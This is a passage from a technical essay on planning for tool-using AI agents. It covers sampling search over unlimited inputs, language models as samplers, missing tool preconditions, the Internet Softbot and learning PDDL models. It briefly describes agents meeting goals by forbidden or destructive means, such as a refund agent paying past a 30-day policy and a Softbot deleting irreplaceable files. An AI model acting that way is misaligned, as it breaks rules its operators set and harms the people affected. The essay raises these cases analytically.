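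The exception for infinitely many constants doesn't apply here, because a created object has to be new. Corrêa suggests ignoring this requirement when computing a heuristic, for example by treating all objects created by the same action as interchangeable. This limits the number of objects and gives the planner an estimate of the distance to the goal, though not an exact answer.

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to combine web services, which are programs that other programs can call over the internet, much like today's tools. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) treats this as a planning problem in which each service can create new constants to represent its outputs. It also allows an incomplete initial state, since users rarely supply all the relevant information. El Falou, Bouzid and colleagues also let services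 create and eliminate objects, so a goal could include an object that the plan would create. Both approaches required formal models of the services, which a tool schema does not provide.

### Does a length limit solve the problem?

Real tools limit the length of the text they accept. A shop's software might allow 20 characters for the reason for a refund and store each price in a fixed number of bits, and its database has a maximum size. The possible calls and states are then finite, so planning is decidable again.

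However, a planner still could not list the calls. The standard set of printable characters has 95 members, including the space, so the number of 20-character strings is

95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10³⁹.

A computer testing a billion strings per second would need about 10²³ years to try them all. By comparison, even the 477-block problem has only 455,058 ground actions. Decidability guarantees only that some procedure will eventually stop. Erol and colleagues found that, even without long strings, the hardest finite planning problems can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description.

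There are fewer real choices than strings. Most strings are gibberish, and "arrived broken" and "broken on arrival" would probably have the same effect on the shop's records. But a planner can merge equivalent inputs only if it has a model of what the tool does with them. Amounts of money are easier to list. If the order cost $52 and the shop refunds whole cents, a program has only 5,200 possible amounts to list.

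### Sampling instead of listing

Planning researchers have studied unlimited numbers more than unlimited text. They use the term "control parameter" for a numeric input that can take any value in a range. *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of turning right by some angle and pouring some number of liters. Earlier planners such as POPCORN and NextFLAP mostly treat the number as a constraint. They keep a range of possible values while choosing actions, and a mathematical solver finds suitable values. This requires formulas that connect each number to its effects.

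In *Handling Infinite Domain Parameters*, Aso-Mollar and colleagues instead treat each value as a choice that the search has to make. Their method, Sampling Best-First Search, keeps a queue of states with scores, where lower is better, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the state with the lowest score from the queue.
2. Stop if it satisfies the goal.
3. Otherwise, choose one applicable action and its input values at random, and add the resulting state to the queue.
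4. Put the original state back in the queue with a worse score.

An ordinary best-first search is done with a state once it has listed all the state's successors. When an action accepts unlimited inputs, the search can never list them all, so the state has to stay in the queue. Giving it a worse score stops the search from sampling the same state forever.

A small problem from Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimality of Numeric Planning with Control Variables*, shows how this works. An agent stands at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 10 or beyond. Each move goes left or right by any distance from 0 to 5. Let a state's score be the remaining distance plus the number of times the search has already sampled from that state. With one possible series of random choices, the search would run like this:

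| Step | State taken (score) | Random move | New state (score) | Old state's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (10) | right 2 | 2 (8) | 11 |
| 2 | 2 (8) | left 1.5 | 0.5 (9.5) | 9 |
| 3 | 2 (9) | right 4 | 6 (4) | 10 |
| 4 | 6 (4) | right 4.5 | 10.5 (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 10.5 (0) | none: goal reached | | |

After the poor move in step 2, position 2 still had a better score than position 0.5, so the search tried position 2 again. The final plan is to move right by 2, then 4, then 4.5.

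Aso-Mollar and colleagues tested the method on 140 problems from seven domains, with a ten-minute limit on each. A greedy version, which ignores the cost of the plan so far, as in the example, solved 136 when it drew values uniformly and its penalty grew logarithmically. With the same settings, the method solved only 31 when the score included that cost. When the best run for each problem is counted, the greedy version solved all 140 and NextFLAP solved far fewer, although NextFLAP's plans were shorter on problems both solved.

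The 2026 paper adds a cap on the penalty, which rises from one run to the next. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, the cap also limits how far the plan's cost can exceed the minimum. The new method solved 223 of 280 problems, compared with 196 for NextFLAP and 165 for the earlier sampling method.

A standard heuristic for numeric planning is computed from all the actions that could achieve a condition, but a control parameter makes that set infinite. Aso-Mollar and colleagues made it finite by keeping only the ends of each range. An action that adds between 3 and 13 to one quantity and between −15 and −5 to another becomes four actions, one for each combination of extremes. In the 2026 tests, a heuristic based on this idea solved 249 of 320 problems, compared with 139 for a heuristic that counted unmet goals. The method has no obvious equivalent for text, since a set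 of sentences has no lowest or highest member.

### Will sampling always find a plan?

Aso-Mollar and colleagues present a theorem that Sampling Best-First Search is probabilistically complete: if a problem has a solution, the probability that the search has found one by step *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. The theorem requires that the sampler give a positive probability density to every applicable action and choice of values, and that the penalty for returning to a state keep increasing from some point on.

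The proof considers one successor of one state. If each sample has probability *p* > 0 of producing it, the probability of missing it *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which approaches zero as *k* grows. The search should therefore produce every successor eventually. Rising penalties should also bring every queued state to the front eventually. If both hold, the search would follow any solution to the goal.

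But an outcome can have a positive density and still have zero probability. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 5 has a density of 0.2 everywhere in that range, yet the probability of drawing exactly 3 is zero. The paper notes that the search has zero probability of sampling the same successor twice. With *p* = 0, the probability of missing the successor stays at 1 however many samples the search takes. If the agent on the line had to stop at exactly position 3, random moves would almost certainly never get it there.

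The goal of reaching 10 or beyond doesn't have this problem, because a range of moves will achieve it. Research on robot motion has long included such a condition. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018) proved in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* that a widely used random search for robot paths is probabilistically complete, provided that some solution path keeps a certain distance from the obstacles, which a path through a gap exactly as wide as the robot would not.

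Limiting the values also works. The 2026 paper uses only rational numbers and requires every possible decision to have a nonzero probability. Uniform sampling cannot meet this requirement for all the rational numbers in a range, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. It can meet it in the experiments, which limit values to three decimal places and so allow only 5,001 values from 0 to 5. More possible values still make the search harder. The new method solved all 20 drone problems with whole numbers but only ten of the 20 with decimals.

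The condition that penalties keep increasing also needs correcting, because a penalty can increase forever without exceeding 1, as in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. A score of 4 would then never rise above 5, so the search would never get to a state with a score of 8. The 2026 paper requires the penalty to tend to infinity, as all three penalties in the 2025 experiments did.

Even this is not enough for the greedy version. Suppose a robot has two goals, and the heuristic counts how many it has not met. A one-way door leads to an endless corridor where the robot meets one goal but can never meet the other. Every new position in the corridor scores 1, while the starting state scores 2, so the search keeps choosing the newest position in the corridor and never returns to the start. The 2025 proof uses a score that includes the cost so far, which rises with each step down the corridor. The proof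 therefore does not cover the greedy version, which solved most of the problems.

### When only exact values will do

Many planning problems have solutions with no room for error. A robot's hand, for example, has to be exactly where the block is. Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018), in *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning*, explain a way around this with two numbers, *x* and *y*, each between −2 and 2. The numbers must satisfy three constraints:

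- *y* is −1, 0 or 1
- *x* + *y* = 0
- *x* − *y* ≥ 0

Instead of guessing both inputs, a program can choose *y* from its three permitted values and then calculate *x* = −*y*. Two of the three resulting pairs, (1, −1) and (0, 0), satisfy the last constraint, whereas drawing *x* and *y* uniformly has no chance of success.

*PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) builds this idea into a planning language by adding procedures called streams, which take existing values and produce new ones. When the task is to move a block, one stream proposes a position, another proposes a grasp, and a third uses both to calculate how the robot's arm should bend. The planner solves a series of ordinary PDDL problems, each finite but larger than the last, as the streams supply more values. Planning of this kind is undecidable, but the planner will find a plan if the streams can supply the values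 for one.

The refund also uses earlier results as later inputs. But unlike the refund's steps, each stream comes with a declaration of what its inputs must satisfy and what will be true of its outputs.

### A language model as the sampler

When an agent writes a tool call, its language model replaces the random sampler. The model generates a tool name and inputs from the request and the results so far. A search over tool calls can get several proposals from the model at each point without considering the rest of the 3.6 × 10³⁹ strings.

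Unlike uniform sampling, a model puts most of its probability on inputs that make sense. If each proposal independently has a 20% chance of working, the probability that ten all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten uniform samples would probably not include a single readable sentence. Planning researchers have tried something similar with numbers: Aso-Mollar and colleagues mention a 2024 method in which a neural network selects the values of control parameters.

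Concentrating on likely inputs means neglecting others. This mostly helped the small Blocksworld models that Emami and colleagues trained on a classical planner's plans, but it is harmful when the solution depends on a move that usually looks unhelpful.

*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2020) explains that samplers should eventually cover every feasible value because other constraints may rule out some of the samples. For example, if the customer used a $5 coupon on the $40 kettle, the shop may refund only $35. A model that always proposes $40, a sensible first guess, will never complete the refund.

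A search that relies on a language model to propose inputs may be incomplete in practice, even if the model seems to satisfy the condition for completeness. In principle, the model assigns every token a positive probability at each step, so every possible string has one too. But many systems discard all but the most likely tokens or always choose the top one, which reduces the probability of most strings to zero. Even without such a cutoff, the search is very unlikely to try an input with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If it doesn't, it will miss any plan that needs this input, and the failure may look the same as if no plan existed. If the customer ordered the kettle under a partner's name and the model proposes only the customer's own name and email address, the agent could wrongly conclude that there was no order.

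A program could restore the formal guarantee by occasionally ignoring the model and choosing an input at random. If it did this 10% of the time, it would propose any particular amount up to $52 about once in 52,000 attempts, which is slow but feasible. A particular 20-character string would take about 3.6 × 10⁴⁰ attempts, so the guarantee would have no practical value for such strings.

New information helps much more than extra samples. Before the agent calls list_orders, its model has almost no chance of writing the order number O-5530. Once the number appears in a result, the model can easily copy it.

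### Copied and composed inputs

An agent copies some tool inputs from the request or from earlier results, so it usually has few candidates to consider. It has to compose other inputs itself, and the choices for those are almost unlimited. The refund task has both kinds of input.

| Input | Where it comes from | Plausible candidates | How many would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number for get_order | Copied from the result of list_orders | 2 | 1 |
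| Amount for issue_refund | Copied or calculated from the prices | A few: 40, 12 or 52, plus partial refunds | 1 |
| Reason for issue_refund | Composed | Practically unlimited | Very many |
| Text of the message to the customer | Composed | Practically unlimited | Very many |
| Query for find_customer, if the email address fails | Composed from clues in the message | Many | Perhaps 1 or 2 |

If a task needs only copied inputs, a program can list every candidate at each step. The same is true of planning with object creation, where new objects keep appearing but each state contains only finitely many. Soutchanski and Liu (2025), in *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains*, study when this holds for planning without a fixed list of objects. One of their examples is based on a television game in which players combine six given numbers to reach a target, using each number only once. There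 are infinitely many numbers, but a player can combine only those currently available. Six numbers form 15 pairs, so the four basic operations allow at most 90 first moves, counting subtraction and division in both orders. If plan length is also limited, a planner can check every sequence of moves.

Listing copied inputs limits the candidates to values that earlier calls have returned. If list_orders omits older orders, the right order number may not be among the candidates, and the agent then has to find another call that returns it.

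An input that the model has to compose can be easy to get right. Thousands of different sentences would serve as the reason for a refund, just as many different moves take the agent on the line past position 10. Composed inputs are hard when few possible inputs would work, as with a search that matches only one spelling of a name or a database command that must be exactly right. An agent cannot copy these inputs from an earlier result, and a program cannot list all the possibilities, so finding them depends on how much probability the model assigns to them.

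## What does a planner lose when actions have no stated preconditions?

A call may still fail after the inputs are narrowed to a few candidates. An agent can have the right order number and amount and still try to refund an order that the shop has already refunded. A classical planner catches this kind of mistake by checking preconditions before it adds an action to a plan. It also uses preconditions to work backward from the goal, estimate how far away the goal is, and prove that no plan exists.

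### What preconditions do in a search

Preconditions let a planner discard 15 of the 18 ground actions at the start of the three-block problem, and the saving grows with every step. Without them, the planner has 18⁴ = 104,976 sequences of four actions to consider. Only 57 of these can run, and one of the 57 builds the tower. The 57 come from three choices of first block, each with 19 possible continuations.

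Stated preconditions narrow the actions available in each state, but a list of tools doesn't shrink this way. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem so that the set of available actions can depend on the state. The refund agent, however, has the same six tools at every step and has to judge for itself which calls would work. Older models were poor at this even in classical domains. In *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo was offered four actions and picked the applicable one 71% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues then had a classical planner supply the applicable actions and used a small language model only to rank them.

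Planners can also start from the goal and work backward, which researchers call regression. The planner picks an action that achieves part of the goal *g* without undoing the rest, then asks what must be true just before that action. The answer is a new goal:

pre(*a*) ∪ (*g* \ add(*a*)).

The textbook chapter *Planning with Certainty*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the example of a robot that brings coffee to Sam. Only delivering coffee achieves the goal, and its preconditions are that the robot is in Sam's office and has coffee. A planner working backward takes these preconditions as its new goal. Picking up coffee leaves the robot in the coffee shop, so the robot must then move to the office before delivering it. If delivery had no preconditions, the new goal would be empty, and the planner would return a one-action plan in which the robot delivers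 coffee it doesn't have. Working backward from "the kettle is refunded" through the schema for issue_refund fails in the same way, because nothing in the new goal would lead the planner to look at the order first.

The third use is estimating distance in the simplified problem without deletions, which researchers call the relaxed problem. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, describe a heuristic of this kind from an earlier planner, HSP. Every fact that is already true has a weight of 0. Any other fact *f* has the weight

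1 + the smallest total weight of pre(*a*), over all actions *a* that add *f*.

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the goal facts. If no action has preconditions, the total weight of each action's preconditions is 0, so every fact that some action can add has a weight of 1. The estimate is then the number of unmet goals.

The difference appears after two moves in the three-block problem, where the goals are A on B and B on C. The second opening in the table puts A on B too early, before B is on C.

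| Opening | Actions still needed | Estimate with preconditions | Estimate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(B), stack(B, C) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| pick-up(A), stack(A, B) | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With preconditions, the estimate for the bad opening is too low but still higher than for the good one, because picking up B requires B to be clear, which requires taking A off. Without them, the two openings get the same estimate. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, also extracts a plan for the relaxed problem and uses it to reject the bad opening. After that opening, the relaxed plan begins by taking A off B, which destroys a goal FF has just achieved. Without preconditions, the relaxed plan would be the single action stack(B, C), and FF would not detect the problem.

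A planner can estimate how far it is from a goal in business software if someone has recorded the preconditions of the software's actions. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) applies FF's heuristic to processes such as handling a customer quote. Actions other than archiving require that nobody has archived the quote. A relaxed plan can archive the quote first and then take those actions anyway, so the estimate ignores some conflicts, but it still counts the steps needed to meet the preconditions.

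Finally, preconditions let a planner prove that a task is impossible. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, base such proofs on a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no applicable action can leave. In Sokoban, once a box is against an outer wall, the player can push it along the wall but never away from it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall. If the goal square is not along that wall, the task has no solution. Without the precondition about where the player stands, the planner would treat pushing the box away from the wall as possible, and the proof would fail.

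An independent program can check these proofs. With one heuristic, Fast Downward found 212 tasks unsolvable and wrote proofs for 136 of them within its time and memory limits. The checker confirmed 123 within its own limits.

The refund agent would sometimes benefit from a proof like this. Suppose order O-5512 is unpaid and only paid orders can be refunded. None of the six tools can take a payment, so no sequence of calls can produce a refund, and the agent should tell the customer that. If the planner's model omits the payment requirement, calling issue_refund appears to be a valid plan.

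A planner can still prove that some goals are unreachable, because removing preconditions never makes a working plan invalid. If a goal is unreachable even when every action can run at any time, it is also unreachable under the real rules. For example, if no tool can ship goods, the agent can't send a replacement kettle. But this method only rules out goals that no tool could achieve, and it requires a complete list of what the tools do.

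### Three ways to have no preconditions

A schema without preconditions can describe very different tools. The shop's issue_refund might work in any of the following ways.

An action might have preconditions that nobody wrote down. For example, the payment software rejects a refund while the customer's card payment is still pending. This rule isn't in the schema, so the agent discovers it only by attempting the refund and getting an error.

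Alternatively, issue_refund might always run but sometimes achieve nothing. It accepts any order number and always returns a refund number, but money moves only if the customer has paid. Strictly speaking, this tool has no precondition. It has a conditional effect, which PDDL can express: *when* the order is paid, the order becomes refunded. Rintanen, in *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning*, defines regression in a way that covers such effects. For an order *o* to be refunded after the call, one of two things must be true before it:

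refunded(*o*) or paid(*o*).

If an action's effect is conditional on "paid", a backward search reaches "paid" just as it would if "paid" were a precondition. The FF planner can also estimate distances with conditional effects. A planner therefore loses little if someone has stated the condition, but a schema usually omits it.

A tool can run without being useful. In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,571 working tools from 204 applications for testing agents. They first checked whether each tool ran when its inputs matched the schema, then whether its response was usable, because some tools ran without errors but returned nothing an agent could act on.

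An action without stated preconditions can also succeed when the rules forbid it. The staff handbook limits refunds to 30 days after delivery, but issue_refund will still pay the customer on day 45, and the agent will have broken the rules. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, warned of this problem with an agent whose goal was to bring disk use below 90%. The agent could succeed by deleting irreplaceable files, so a guarantee that its plans achieve the goal would not make them acceptable.

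Several current benchmarks separate tools from rules in this way. *τ*-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent tools for a shop or an airline, along with a written policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes two later benchmarks with the same structure, each with tools, a database, and a policy containing the rules and procedures. An agent that violates the policy scores zero even if it does what the customer wanted, according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic* (2025). Test writers can also miss the rules. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a corrected set of *τ*-bench airline tasks mentions original answer keys that included canceling flights against the policy or issuing certificates without the required preconditions.

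The table shows how much of each use of preconditions is left, assuming that the planner at least knows what a successful refund does.

| Use | Unwritten requirement | Always runs, may achieve nothing | Runs against policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding actions | Lost until an error reveals the requirement | Nothing to discard, since every call can run | Forbidden calls stay in the search |
| Working backward | Lost | Works if someone has stated when the effect occurs | Finds a way to a refund but skips the policy checks |
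| Estimating distance | Reduced to counting unmet goals | Works on the same condition | Too low if the policy requires extra steps |
| Proving that no plan exists | Works only if no tool could ever achieve the goal | Works on the same condition | Can show that a refund is impossible, but not that it is forbidden |

A missing precondition is easiest to supply, in principle, when it comes from a written policy, because the policy already states it. If someone translated the 30-day limit into a precondition, a planner could use it in all four ways, and "no plan exists" would mean "no permitted plan exists". Filling the other two gaps requires facts about the software that may not be in any document.

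### Why an error is better than a plausible wrong answer

Suppose the agent tries to refund $40 on the wrong one of the customer's two orders, O-5512, which contains a lamp. If the software checks the refund reason against the order's contents, it returns an error. The agent can then rule out that call and try O-5530 instead. The mistake adds one call and leaves the shop's records unchanged.

If the software makes no such comparison, it returns refund R-88, as it would have for the right order. The agent then wrongly treats the kettle as refunded, writes to the customer and stops. A search program would also stop, because it would mark this branch as having reached the goal and would not go back to try another.

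The error is a visible failure, and the wrong refund is a silent one. An agent can learn from a visible failure part of what the missing preconditions would have told it, though this uses up a call each time. It learns nothing from a silent failure, and it also has less reason to trust results that look successful. If 80 of 100 calls work and the other 20 all produce errors, any call without an error must have worked. If ten of those 20 look like successes instead, the agent sees 90 apparent successes and can't tell which ten are false. In a longer task, later calls build on those ten, and several studies have measured the damage.

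In one version of issue_refund, the software enforces the unwritten requirements, so violating one produces a visible failure. In another, the call returns a refund number for an unpaid order and fails silently, though a careful agent could discover this by calling get_order afterwards and checking whether the money moved. In the third, the refund violates policy, and get_order doesn't reveal the problem because the records show exactly the refund the agent intended. The agent can detect the violation only by comparing its call with the policy.

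Errors can mislead too. If issue_refund times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, and retrying could pay the customer twice. An error is most useful when it identifies the unmet condition and guarantees that nothing has changed.

### Don't typed inputs already act as preconditions?

A tool schema does restrict when the agent can make a call. For example, get_order requires an order number, so the agent can't call it without one. The order number comes from list_orders, which requires a customer number, and the customer number comes from find_customer. By working backward through these inputs, a planner can put the first three steps of the refund in the right order even though no one has written a precondition.

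This is part of what preconditions do, and it covers what the agent needs to know before a call. But the schemas alone aren't quite enough to produce the sequence of calls. They specify input types but not output types, so the agent has to infer from the name list_orders that the tool returns order numbers. The types are also loose. Order numbers and customer numbers are both text, so get_order("C-207") passes the type check even though C-207 is a customer number. A stricter type, such as the letter O followed by four digits, would catch that mistake.

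Even strict types don't capture the current state of the object an input refers to. O-5530 is a valid order number both before and after the refund, so a second refund of $40 passes every type check. These types also don't capture relations between values, such as whether the amount exceeds the order's price or whether the order belongs to the customer requesting the refund.

In the three-block Blocksworld problem, all 18 ground actions have inputs of the right type, but 15 of them can't run at the start. Types rule out more in Logistics, where they prevent a truck from flying, but they can't establish that a package is on board. FF handles conditions that never change, such as which city a location is in, before its search begins, and types are like those conditions. The search itself depends on the preconditions whose truth changes from one action to the next.

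Current models rarely have trouble with types. Xi and colleagues describe leading models as close to the maximum on schema matching. The nine models they tested failed mainly because they didn't follow constraints, rather than because they called tools incorrectly. This shows that a model can fill in every input correctly and still fail the task. The result doesn't measure how often models violate a tool's own preconditions, because most of the constraints came from the task instructions, such as a demand to check several sources.

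### What the Internet Softbot did about missing knowledge

In the early 1990s, long before language models could use software tools, Etzioni, Weld and others at the University of Washington built the Internet Softbot (short for "software robot"), which carried out requests by running UNIX commands and searching online directories. One of its tools, netfind, looked up email addresses but required the person's city or institution, which Etzioni and Weld wrote into the tool's description as a precondition. To find David McAllester's address, the Softbot could first search a bibliographic database for one of his technical reports, get his institution from it, and pass that to netfind.

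Searching for a report, like find_customer, is a sensing action, which changes what the agent knows but not the world. Planning with sensing actions requires giving up the closed world assumption, because a fact missing from the agent's records may be something it hasn't looked up. In Etzioni and Weld's example, the Softbot is asked to send some memos to "Mitchell at CMU". Even if it has a record of only one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it can't conclude that there are no others.

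Giving up the assumption entirely creates a new problem, since the agent never knows when to stop looking. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, solved this for the Softbot's planner, XII, with local closed-world statements. Each one records that the agent has complete information about one particular topic. The UNIX command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory, so after running it in the directory /tex, XII records both the files it found and the statement that these are all the files in /tex. It then answers questions about facts as follows:

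1. If the fact is in its records, use the recorded value.
2. If the fact is missing but a local closed-world statement covers it, the fact is false.
3. Otherwise, the fact is unknown, and a sensing action may be worthwhile.

A single statement can establish that infinitely many files are not in the directory, which no list of false facts could do. XII also detects when its own actions make a statement obsolete. For example, if it has the length of every file in /papers and then compresses one, its information is no longer complete. Moving a file into the directory can also make the information incomplete, but moving one out does not.

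Golden and colleagues tested XII on two sets of file-handling problems, with and without these statements.

| Problems | Local closed-world statements? | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The benefit was much larger in the set that included impossible problems. With the statements, the Softbot could quickly determine that the object of its search didn't exist. Without them, it kept running commands to look for it and left eight of the 22 problems unfinished at the limit of 100 seconds each, so the table understates the difference. It also ran 16 unnecessary `ls` commands in a typical file search.

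The refund agent could use the same idea. If list_orders returns all of a customer's orders, two results mean there are exactly two, and the agent can stop searching. But Golden and colleagues could rely on `ls -a` because they had written a formal model of it, with its preconditions (such as that the directory is readable), its effects and a procedure for interpreting its output. The agent can't tell from a description such as "Lists a customer's orders" whether the list is complete. It may miss an older order if it assumes so, or search forever if it never does.

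XII's other assumptions also fail with tools described only in prose. It required a full list of each action's effects, but issue_refund may send an email that its description doesn't mention. It assumed that its information was correct, but after a silent failure, some of that information is wrong. It also assumed that nothing else changed the world unnoticed, which is false in a busy shop even when the tools are perfectly documented. The Softbot partly addressed this last problem by giving its beliefs expiration times and recovering from errors caused by outdated information.

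Golden and colleagues also acknowledged that any agent that acts before its plan is complete can make a solvable problem unsolvable, because some actions are irreversible. An agent that learns preconditions by making calls cannot always reverse a forbidden refund, whereas a planner that searches only in its own model can backtrack.

Later research reduced what a planner had to know about the world. Babaian and Schmolze (2006), in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, handled worlds whose objects are unknown or infinite in number, and Tuan, Baral and Son, in *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states*, worked backward from a goal with incomplete information. Both methods still need a formal model of every action. Etzioni and Weld wrote such a model by hand for each new tool, and *Contract2Tool* (2026) investigates whether a program can learn these models instead.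 Given such models of an agent's tools, a program can again discard calls whose preconditions are unmet, as *ToolGate* (2026) does.

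## Can missing preconditions and effects be reconstructed?

Etzioni and Weld wrote a formal model of each of the Internet Softbot's tools by hand, which a company with hundreds of tools would rather avoid. A language model can instead write the preconditions and effects from a description of each action, or a program can infer them from records of past actions. Both approaches work well in small, tidy domains, but they are much less reliable when a rule is unwritten and no record shows what happens when someone breaks it.

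### Writing rules from a description

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions from short descriptions. The actions came from Logistics, a tire-changing domain and a household with a one-armed robot. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the predicates it invented, so that later actions could reuse them. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, because a predicate invented late can matter for an early action. For example, GPT-4 might overlook that a cupboard can be closed when the robot reaches into it, until it writes an action for opening cupboards.

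Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's rules, three in syntax and the rest in content, such as missing preconditions and effects. The rule for picking up an object did not account for anything stacked on top of it, even though the prompt included two Blocksworld actions as examples. GPT-4 fixed every error after feedback in plain English, such as that a mashed item can no longer be picked up. With the corrected rules, Fast Downward solved 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 Logistics tasks. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. The high scores depended on experts who already knew the right rules.

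Huang and Zhang had GPT-4o write complete PDDL files for 100 Blocksworld problems without help from experts. A planner found plans for 64 of the problems, and 60 of those plans were valid under the real rules. When GPT-4o was asked for the plans directly, only 33 were valid. But the descriptions in this test listed every precondition and effect, so GPT-4o only had to translate them into PDDL. Scores fell when the wording became more natural. A person who reads that the robot can move only the top block of a stack understands that the block must be clear, but models often left this condition out.

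More recent systems let the model revise its PDDL. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts the files, runs a planner and reads the error messages. Then, for up to four rounds, it chooses a specialized prompt to fix the most pressing problem, such as bad syntax or a constraint missing from the draft. On four PlanBench tests, the system raised GPT-5.4's average score from 28% to 98%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% with or without it.

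GPT-5.4's gain is hard to interpret. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same tests without help, so something other than planning ability may have lowered GPT-5.4's unaided score. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the plans against stored answers instead of using a validator. When it graded the same answers three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points. PlanBench's prompts also state the rules, so these tests again measure translation.

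In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had the model build each problem in small steps instead of writing one long file. The model calls tools that add objects, initial facts or goals, one or several at a time, to a problem stored in a planning library. The library immediately rejects inconsistent additions, such as a fact about an undeclared object. Across 2,550 problems, Qwen 3.5 described 0.24% incorrectly with the tools, compared with 7.06% when it wrote the PDDL file directly. For GPT-OSS, the error rates were 0.59% and 5.53%. Saraiva and Kirste supplied the rules for every action, so the model wrote only the problem. A similar library could check new actions too, but it would not reject a refund action that omits the payment requirement, because the action is still consistent without it.

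### A planner can't detect a missing precondition

Two systems from 2026 come closer to the refund agent's situation, because they start from descriptions that leave out preconditions and effects. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts relations such as "robot at room" from short action descriptions and looks up the words in databases of English meanings. A language model uses this information to write the PDDL. Several planners then try one sample problem. If they all fail, language models discuss the error messages and revise the rules. The process ends as soon as one planner finds a plan. Liu and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods across ten domains.

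This feedback can reveal a missing effect or an unnecessary precondition, since either can stop a planner from reaching the goal. But it can't reveal a missing precondition, because a refund action with no preconditions would pass the test immediately.

*PDDLCoder* adds a check for this. Its agent receives a general description of the domain, the names of the actions and their parameters, and the problem. It can edit PDDL files, check their syntax, run a planner and send the resulting plan to a reviewer. The reviewer is a second language model prompt that compares the plan with the original description without access to the PDDL. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 106 problems from four domains, running each problem once with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

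| System | Problems solved | Plans that failed under the real rules |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 (89.6%) | 9 |
| PDDLCoder without the reviewer | 73 (68.9%) | 28 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier system with a fixed series of steps | 48 (45.3%) | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash planning directly | 79 (74.5%) | 27 |

Removing the reviewer tripled the number of plans that looked finished but didn't work. The number of problems solved fell most in a domain where a robot sorts colored rings onto pegs, from 28 of 30 to 12. The PDDL often omitted the rule that the robot can't move a ring while another is on top of it, an omission that a planner would never report as an error.

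Direct planning also did better than writing PDDL without a reviewer. PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems overall than direct planning, mostly because of the Satellite domain, where it solved 34 of 36 problems and direct planning solved 20. Direct planning solved 29 of the 30 ring problems, which Laule and colleagues wrote specially for the benchmark. But it solved none of the problems with more than 100 objects, so the formal rules seem most useful when problems are large.

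The reviewer could catch the error with the rings by knowing how physical objects behave. A model might likewise guess that a shop refunds only paid orders. But it could not work out that this shop's limit is 30 days after delivery rather than 14, because general knowledge about refunds doesn't determine the number.

### Inferring rules from records

A program might be able to use a shop's records to reconstruct the preconditions and effects that the shop's descriptions leave out. Effects are easier, because the program can compare the state before a call with the state after it. For preconditions, it can start with every fact that was true before one successful call and remove any that was false before another successful call.

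Suppose a log contains three successful refunds, all for paid orders that had arrived less than 30 days earlier. One item wasn't broken, and another cost more than $100. The program can conclude that neither damage nor a price under $100 is necessary. Payment and the 30-day limit remain possible preconditions, as does anything else the three refunds happen to share. If a refund then fails for an order that differs from the successful ones only in being unpaid, payment must be required.

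An agent can't learn the shop's 30-day refund limit from failed calls, because issue_refund also works on day 45. If staff have followed the limit carefully, the log contains only refunds made within 30 days, and that pattern could reflect a precondition or a coincidence. The agent could test the software by issuing a late refund, but this would break the shop's policy and leave the agent believing that late refunds are allowed.

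Under stricter assumptions, a program can recover exact rules without any data on states. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents an algorithm, SIFT, that does this using only a record of actions and their inputs. SIFT lists possible sets of actions that change some hidden fact, then tests each set against the record. It assumes that an action never makes a fact true when it is already true, or false when it is already false, so the actions that change a fact must alternate between making it true and making it false.

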